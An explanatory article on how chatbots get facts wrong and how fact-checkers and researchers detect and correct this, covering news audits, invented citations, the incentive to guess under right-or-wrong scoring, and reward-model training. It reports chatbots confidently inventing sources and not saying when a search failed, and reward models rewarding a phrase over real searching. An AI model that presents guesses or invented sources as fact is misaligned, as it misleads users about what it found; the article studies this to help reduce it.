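Pope Francis died in April 2025. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him when at least one broadcaster asked who the pope was. The errors probably had different causes. Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer, so it had the information and failed to use it. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, but the article doesn't contain the claim, so the answer may well have come from its training data.

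The date of a cited page helps a checker tell whether the search failed or the model misread what it found. The checker should suspect the search if the page is older than the change that the answer missed, and a misreading if the page is newer. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The search had returned an old page, and the model presented it as current. In an answer to Radio France, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as still only a possibility, but the White House page it cited had the correct information, so the model had misread the search result.

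Chatbots have the most trouble with news that changes quickly. A significant problem other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A checker must compare a death toll with what was known when the chatbot answered, because the correct figure may have changed since.

Newer models still give outdated answers. ISD found that DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on old information more than the other models in its 2026 audit. Full Fact reported the same weakness in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the first report from its benchmark for comparing models. Its team asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation behind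 the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Asking every day makes up for a weakness of the Tow Center test, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. It also helps show why an answer was wrong. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, and no relevant page changed in between, the information was probably already available on Sunday.

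### Before and after a fact check appears

An earlier trial by Full Fact, published in August 2026, comes closer to separating a failed search from an absence of evidence. From February, reporters who were about to publish a fact check wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, then asked again after publication. The second time, the chatbots had something reliable to find, which they may not have had before.

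Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. It counted an error once even if several models made it, and it did not give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these figures.

The chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published a fact check. Every model that had accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to answer correctly about fake images of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still treated the images as real. Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

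That was the only new error among the six. The other five had persisted although a correction was online, so they are the most likely cases of a chatbot failing to find existing information. Their causes may still differ. A search index may not have included the article yet, or a model may have found it and misread it.

Both companies that replied objected to the method. Full Fact had used an API, which lets software use a model directly. OpenAI said this did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. It also said it mattered that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. That objection is fair if the answers are treated as a test of image recognition. But a chatbot that can't open a post should say so, and ChatGPT instead described one fake image, supposedly of a political rally, as a car boot sale.

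Google said that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also repeated two of its errors after publication. Google ran its retest only after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks on the claims were presumably already online, so the retest is weak evidence of how the website would have answered before then.

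### Better results on state propaganda

The most favourable results come from an experiment that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

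On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. In one example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

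NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, this time counting as failures only answers that did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass with a single sound link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results. Bing no longer produces a summary for the queries that NPR passed on to Microsoft, which removes the error but doesn't provide the correct answer.

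One of the failures involved information that didn't exist. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A checker would search the magazine's archive, find no such article and treat its absence as the main finding.

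Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that chatbots give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Searching in several languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, described chatbots finding the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time, which usually improves the answer. This gives checkers an easy way to test for missed sources, because a source that turns up on the second attempt could have been found on the first.

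NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, tested in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news, repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That figure is similar to the remaining quarter in NPR's test, but NPR's quarter also includes muddled answers that were partly right, and the two tests used different claims and different sets of chatbots.

### Which figures can be compared

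| Audit | Answers collected | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | Over 60% wrong |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Answer questions about the news | 45% with a significant problem |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Respond to false claims in the news | Over 28% repeated the claim |
| Full Fact, trial | From February 2026 | Assess claims and images circulating online | 39 errors, no rate |
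| NPR | July 2026 | Answer questions about state propaganda | About three-quarters debunked |
| ISD | 2026 | Answer questions about US elections | 12% potentially misleading, another 16% incomplete |

The tasks in the table differ too much for the results to show steady progress, even though they appear to improve from top to bottom. Finding one particular article is harder than answering a question that hundreds of pages cover. A "significant problem" in the EBU and BBC study could also be missing context or a blurred line between fact and opinion, neither of which counts in the Tow Center's test.

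None of these figures measures how often chatbots fail to find information that exists, either. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers in the EBU and BBC study, but that figure includes answers with no link and answers that link to real pages that don't support the claim. The false replies about missing coverage appear only as examples, without a count.

Comparisons within one audit are more reliable because every chatbot got the same questions under the same rules. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. A single product can also shift an average. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would fall from 31% to about 18%, and the headline figure from 45% to about 34%.

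In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in a similar test in December 2024 to 37% in 2025. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the BBC switched from paid or business versions of three of the chatbots to free ones. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times and became no more accurate, while Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

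After the 2025 study, the EBU's members looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the study's 45% figure. That figure comes from tests of free products in mid-2025, such as ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model by the time the study came out.

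## When a chatbot inserts something that does not exist

An invented source gives the checker something to look for, which a missed source doesn't. The answer about Harnwick Lido, the fictional pool, cited a nonexistent study by Peters and Lund, which gave the checker two surnames and a year to search for. But a search can also fail to find a real source that is obscure, so the checker has to judge how strongly an empty result suggests that the source was invented.

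### Kinds of invention and how to test for them

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented references by what was false in them. They came from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and three to five reviewers had read each paper. The easiest to spot were two unfinished templates, one of which listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

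Sixty-six references did not match any real work in any detail. One credited John Smith and Jane Doe with an article in a particular issue of an engineering journal. A checker can test this by opening that issue and reading its table of contents. Extra details help because each one gives the checker another place to look.

Another 27 mixed real and false details. One named nine researchers who published a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, issue and page numbers. A checker who searches for the names will find real people working on the right subject, and may stop there. Looking for the title in an author's list of publications and comparing every detail would reveal the errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes the reverse case, a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely the wrong authors, all of them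 prominent in the field.

A working link can make an invented reference more convincing. In four of the references Ansari sorted, a working link led to a different paper, and Ansari recorded this as a secondary fault in 29. A checker has to read the title on the page that opens. The counts are rough because Ansari sorted the references alone and many fit several categories.

A citation can pass all of these tests even if the page is real but doesn't contain the finding. Claude cited a real paper for its claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, so the only way to check the claim was to look for the finding in the paper. Illingworth asks chatbots to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim, then looks for that sentence in the source, because the chatbot may have invented the quote too. He writes that invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own chats. He now gets real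 sources with exaggerated findings, such as a correlation that the chatbot reports as a cause.

To catch an invented quotation, the checker searches for the exact words and then for the speaker. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists five supposed EFF experts quoted by a site called News-USA Today. None of them exists. After the EFF contacted the site, the site quoted an EFF executive director who doesn't exist either. Richman doesn't establish that a chatbot wrote the articles, but the same searches work on a chatbot's answer. Checking is harder when the speaker is real, because a genuine remark may exist only in a recording or in another language. A reporter could ring the speaker and ask, but paid checkers generally work from published material.

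An invented figure is often the hardest to catch because it has no author or title to look up, and a search for "27%" brings up many unrelated pages. The checker has to find out who first measured it, or who could have. If many pages repeat the figure but none leads to a survey or dataset, the claim has no support. The checker should also try simple arithmetic on the figures in the cited source, since the chatbot may have calculated the number correctly from them.

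### What an empty search proves

A checker can prove that something doesn't exist only by consulting a complete list. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statutes they cited against a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15–21% of the citations seemed to be invented. That share fell to 0.1–1.1% when the same answers were checked against a much fuller version ten weeks later.

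The thinner database made 54 real provisions look invented. The fuller database flagged four provisions. Two had article numbers beyond the end of their legal code, so they do not exist. A third was real, but no court decision in the database cited it. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, which parliament may have repealed.

Journal issues and conference proceedings list all their papers, but no list covers everything anybody has said or measured. For most claims, the checker therefore relies on a search that should have found the source if it existed. The checker can test the search by looking for something similar that is known to exist, such as another article from the same journal and year. If the catalogue has that article but not the doubtful one, this is some evidence that the doubtful one does not exist.

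Many references that software fails to match are real. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, couldn't match 939 of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. Garbled text explained 737 of those failures, and only 48 references, less than 1% of the total, had no recognisable match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking programs. The most sensitive caught 32 of 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of 71 sound ones.

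People then have to separate the invented references from the false alarms. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references and judged 739 to be invalid.

A search for an invented reference can also find a match, because authors copy references from each other. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the title, so an invented reference that enough people had copied would pass. The checker should look for the work itself, because citations are weak evidence that it exists.

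Some references remain doubtful after a thorough search. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) presents a checking program that labels these "potential" rather than real or invented. A human checker can do something similar by choosing "not enough information" and noting where they searched.

### Why models invent rare facts

In a 2025 OpenAI paper, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang offer two explanations for hallucination. One is statistical and concerns the base model, which is the model after its first training on text but before companies turn it into a chatbot.

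Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Under an estimate devised by Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text, and no pattern would help the model infer them. The model still writes a date, because it has learned to write the way its training text does, and that date is almost always wrong. The paper concludes that such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text is true.

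The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and ordinary training keeps it small. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms lower the 20% by about one percentage point.

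This follows from a more general result. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, so a base model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is true. If it can only guess whether statements about a certain kind of fact are true, it misjudges half of them, and nearly everything it writes about those facts will be wrong.

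The statistical explanation fits references well. Their format is regular, so a model reproduces it easily, but the title and page numbers of an obscure paper may appear only once in the training text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study of economics references in which GPT-3.5 became less reliable as topics became more specialised.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

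Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but OpenAI's second explanation is that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing, a guess earns 0.5 points on average. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Abstaining earns 0 in both cases, so the model should guess under the first rule and abstain under the second. The table gives the average score for a guess under several penalties:

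| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, along with the penalty for a mistake. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), so a guess made with exactly that confidence has an expected score of 0. At 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper mistakenly prints 2.

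The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, with no penalty, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 per 100 questions. With a 3-point penalty per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −201 because it gets 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 26 wrong and scores −56. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, though neither was told about a penalty.

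### Objections to the two explanations

The statistical result applies only to base models. As OpenAI's paper points out, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The result can explain where invented content comes from, but not why it remains after later training.

*Innovation* (2026) describes two simplifications in the 2024 work by Kalai and Vempala on which the statistical explanation builds. First, that work does not define truth separately from the training material, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. Second, it covers only text written without a prompt. The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstentions and separates true statements from false ones. It still assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but including some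 would probably only increase the errors.

The explanation based on scoring has a bigger gap. The paper proves that guessing gets the best score on a right-or-wrong test, but it doesn't measure how much such tests influence how companies train their models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions while right-or-wrong tests were still the norm, so a company can evidently reduce guessing before everyone else changes their scoring.

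Penalties also work only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that later training can disrupt calibration and that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories for long answers. A biography with one wrong date counts as "wrong", just like one with twenty invented events.

### From a failed search to an invented answer

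Web access doesn't remove a chatbot's incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing, a chatbot whose test answers are marked only right or wrong might still earn a point by guessing, but it can't earn one by saying it doesn't know.

Suppose someone asks how old Harnwick Lido's winter swimmers are. The chatbot searches and finds the timetable and some general articles about cold-water swimming, but nothing on the swimmers' ages. It could say that it found no survey. But sentences that report such figures often begin with "According to", followed by surnames, a year and a percentage, and the chatbot can complete that pattern without any source. Someone who reads about the invented study can't tell that the search failed. A checker who finds that the study doesn't exist should therefore also search for the swimmers' ages, in case the chatbot missed a real survey.

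Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked for invented links in the answers of ten systems with web search. When a link didn't open, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy.

Every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models counted as invented under this test. OpenAI's research agent, which searches in many steps, had a similar share of dead links, but nearly two-thirds of them led to pages that had once existed. A real search sometimes returns a page that has since disappeared, so a model whose dead links are all invented probably wrote those addresses without taking them from search results. The addresses that Grok 3 made up in the Tow Center's test may have arisen the same way.

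Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links, 13%. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may have blended the addresses of several pages, but they couldn't see inside the system. Invented links are fairly easy to remove. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were confirmed dead. The tool can't check whether a working page supports the claim.

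### Hallucination or honest error

Checkers also need a rule for wrong answers that express doubt. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. The competition uses two collections of human-labelled answers. Under the guidelines for the first, an invented or unsupported claim counts as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. A wrong answer that comes with hesitation or an admission of not knowing counts as an error but not a hallucination.

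If no such study exists, "Peters and Lund (2019) found that half of the winter swimmers are over sixty" is a hallucination, while "There may be a study by Peters and Lund, but I'm not sure" is an error. The distinction makes sense because the doubt warns the user, but the user may still waste time looking for the study. A checker should therefore record that the study doesn't exist and how confidently the chatbot mentioned it.

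A confident answer can also mislead when the fact it states is right. The model answered 1945 when asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The year was correct, but he graduated from the University of Damascus. The model did not correct the false premise, and the annotators labelled its answer a hallucination.

Under the second collection's stricter guidelines, a single wrong date, figure, quotation or citation makes the whole answer a hallucination, even if its main conclusion is right. These guidelines make no exception for doubt. Part of the competition combines the two collections, so the same label doesn't always mean the same thing.

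### How often models invent references

Some researchers measure what models write, and others count the inventions that reach published papers:

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 375,440 references from 13 models | 14–95% invented, depending on the model |
| Rao and colleagues | About 23,000 links from ten systems with web search | 3–13% invented, depending on the system |
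| Ovcharov | Four models' answers on Ukrainian law | 0.1–1.1% of statute citations missing from the fuller database |
| Zhao and colleagues | Preprints and journal articles, August 2025 | 0.2–1.9% of references invented, depending on the archive |
| *Lancet* audit, in Badalova and Mayr | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | One paper in 277 has an invented reference |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers on AI and security, 2020–2025 | 1.1% have an invalid reference |
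| Ansari | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 1.1% have an invented reference |

The rates for models vary so much partly because the tasks differ. Xu and colleagues asked for lists of computer science papers, and the models composed the references without looking them up. The systems that Rao and colleagues tested could search. Ovcharov's questions concerned well-known legal codes, whose articles probably appear many times in the training text, so the statistical explanation would predict the low rate. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

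Older figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. In 2023, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented, according to a study that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found hallucinations in 31% of 800 replies from real chats, but those chats also took place in 2023, and the count includes replies that ignored the question.

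Invented references in published papers have become more common. The *Lancet* audit found them in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 458 in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. More researchers now write with models, so the increase doesn't mean that the models are getting worse.

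Invalid references also have causes other than chatbots. In Xu and colleagues' sample, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots were in wide use. They estimate that the four archives they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, but their method can't identify which references were invented.

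For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues' rate of invented references is dozens of times higher than the *Lancet* audit's. The audit checked only references with a standard identifier, and many invented references probably have none. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real works as invented because the databases lack them. The true rate is probably between the two.

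Outside science, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Techdirt reported in May 2026 that South Africa had withdrawn its AI policy, which contained fake citations.

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references until they were published in a journal, and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

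## How a checker's label changes a model

A checker's label affects a chatbot only when developers use it. They can train the model to imitate a checker's corrected answer, or to write the kind of answer that checkers prefer when they compare two. They can also combine the labels into a test score that helps them decide what to fix or release. AI companies describe some of this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's training and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists material from "human trainers" among the training data, but gives no amounts.

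### Imitating a corrected answer

Suppose a checker corrects the answer about Harnwick Lido, the fictional pool, by changing the opening year from 1936 to 1963 and replacing the invented study with "I could not find a survey of the swimmers' ages." Developers add the question and the corrected answer to a set of training examples. The training software compares the model's prediction for each next word with the word in the corrected answer, then adjusts the model to make that word more likely. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.

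The model becomes more likely to write 1963, which matters only to people who ask about this pool. It also becomes more likely to report that a search failed, which could help with many other questions.

However, even an accurate correction can teach a model to invent details. If the model's earlier training never mentioned 1963, the example trains it to state a precise year without any basis, and it may do the same for other pools. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Their model was slow to learn examples that contained new facts, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before.

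In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared models that developers had fine-tuned on scientific text with their general-purpose originals. They asked the models for a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, followed by references. The fine-tuned models did worse overall, most consistently on references, while the results for factual claims varied between pairs. One large model's score for real references fell from 0.30 to 0.18 out of 1, but the share of its claims that the source texts supported hardly changed. The fine-tuned models also used more assertive language, even though they assigned lower probabilities to their own words. Some abstained more often. None of this training used checkers' corrections, so the study shows only a possible risk of training models to imitate them.

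### Choosing between two answers

A checker can compare two answers faster than they can rewrite one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a number, its reward. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and P is the predicted probability that a checker will choose A. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so it is 50% when they are equal.

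Let A be "I could not find this" and B an answer that cites an invented source. Suppose 88 of 100 checkers choose A. Each choice of A widens the gap between their rewards in proportion to 1 − P, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to P. The gap stops changing when 88 × (1 − P) = 12 × P, so P = 0.88. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If only 60 checkers choose A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If fewer than half choose A, the gap is negative and the reward model gives the answer with the invented source the higher reward.

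Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with higher rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before, because a chatbot that chases reward without limit tends to produce strange text. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). The table applies this to a chatbot that starts out admitting the failed search 10% of the time and inventing a source the other 90%:

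| Checkers who prefer the honest answer | Reward gap | Honest answers after training, β = 1 | Honest answers after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 14% | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | −0.4 | 7% | 5% |

Even when 88% of checkers favor honest answers, the chatbot may still invent a source in more than half of its answers. A weaker penalty helps when most checkers choose well but does harm when most choose badly.

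Checkers can choose the honest answer 60% of the time overall even if none of them likes invented sources. This would happen if, for example, half of them looked for the study and chose the honest answer 95% of the time, while the other half judged by the text alone and chose it 25% of the time. Style also affects the choice, as in Project Lily, where OpenAI's contractors grade accuracy and warmth together.

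The reward model normally receives only the question and the answer, so it can't check whether Peters and Lund ever published a study. It can learn only which features of the text correlate with checkers' choices, and one of those might be the phrase "I could not find". It could then give high scores to answers containing that phrase, whether or not the chatbot had searched properly. The council's visitor figures do exist, so a checker who rewards "The council has not published visitor figures" helps train the chatbot to miss them. To prevent this, developers also need comparisons in which the information exists, one answer finds it, and the checker has searched thoroughly enough to know which answer is right.

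### Acting on a test score

A label can also affect a model without entering its training data. Developers have checkers or an AI grader label answers from several versions of a model, then compare the versions' averages. If one version invents more links, the developers might repair the search software, collect more training examples or keep the older version.

Developers may also accept a small loss of accuracy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI had updated the model to improve its replies in sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health, and evidently considered the loss acceptable. If every question the model answered was counted as either correct or a hallucination, it abstained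 on only about 5% of the questions in August and 4% in October.

### History: LaMDA, InstructGPT and GPT-4

Google trained its chatbot LaMDA on fact-checkers' work before ChatGPT existed, as Thoppilan and colleagues describe in *LaMDA* (2022). Crowdworkers steered conversations towards factual subjects and marked replies that made claims about the world. Unless they were sure a claim was true, they recorded the search queries they would use to investigate it. They then rewrote the reply using the results and added links. LaMDA learned from about 40,000 annotated turns of conversation to imitate both the checkers' searches and their corrections. For another 9,000 turns, crowdworkers labelled the model's own suggestions correct or incorrect, which helped it rank possible replies.

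OpenAI trained InstructGPT using both imitation and a reward model, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from each pair using the formula above.

The contractors also labelled whether answers based on a supplied text contained made-up content. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, the rate was 41% for GPT-3, about 8% after imitation alone, and 17% after training with the reward model as well. One possible reason for the increase in the last step is that OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation.

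To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and had people label additional comparisons for GPT-4's reward model, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). To reduce false claims about a supplied text, GPT-4 itself listed the made-up content in an answer and rewrote the answer without it, and the two versions became a comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding the first kind of error and 29 points higher at avoiding the second. The gain was larger for the kind of error that GPT-4 had corrected, but a model can also find those errors more easily because it has the text to check against.

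### Training directly for factual accuracy

In 2025, several research groups stopped relying on general preferences and rewarded models for accuracy. An obvious reward is the share of an answer's claims that are true, but a model can raise that share by making fewer claims. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%, and the model can score 100% by keeping only the three claims that are easiest to get right.

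Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that their model's reward rose when its answers became less detailed or less relevant, so they added rewards for detail and relevance. Across six tests, the average hallucination rate then fell by 23.1 percentage points, and the answers became 23% more detailed.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the model only if a check against retrieved documents found no error anywhere in its answer. Hallucinations in long answers fell by 39.3%, with no loss of skill in mathematics or coding. On PopQA, a test of facts about both obscure and well-known subjects, the model gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers, partly because it had learned to abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.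 They report 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In all three projects, software checked the answers during training, because training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. People contribute earlier, by writing the reference answers or testing whether the software judges as a careful checker would.

Companies report similar gains for their products. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to be "more reliable with facts" and give more focused answers (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). By OpenAI's own count, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, 2026). GPT-5.5 Instant is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update.

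Shorter answers could account for some of the 68%. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance. Halving the length therefore makes answers with an error about 45% less common, even though the error rate per claim stays the same.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much correct information went missing along with the errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* pairs each model with its predecessor: gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. The first three columns of figures come from a chart by OpenAI of answers to prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. The last column is calculated from them:

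| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Per answer, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims and 0.5 fewer correct ones than o3, which is a good trade for most users. gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims and 0.9 fewer correct ones than GPT-4o. That may still be worth it, since far fewer answers had a major error and some of the lost claims were probably padding. But an error rate doesn't measure the loss to a user who needed one of the missing facts.

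### Error rates in system cards

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings where the model reasons only briefly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually difficult. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI grader judged the answers, and it sets no error rate that would stop a release.

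In another test in the card, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. It then counted how often a model's final message failed to mention that it couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. When a chatbot does mention it, the user at least knows that the missing information may exist.

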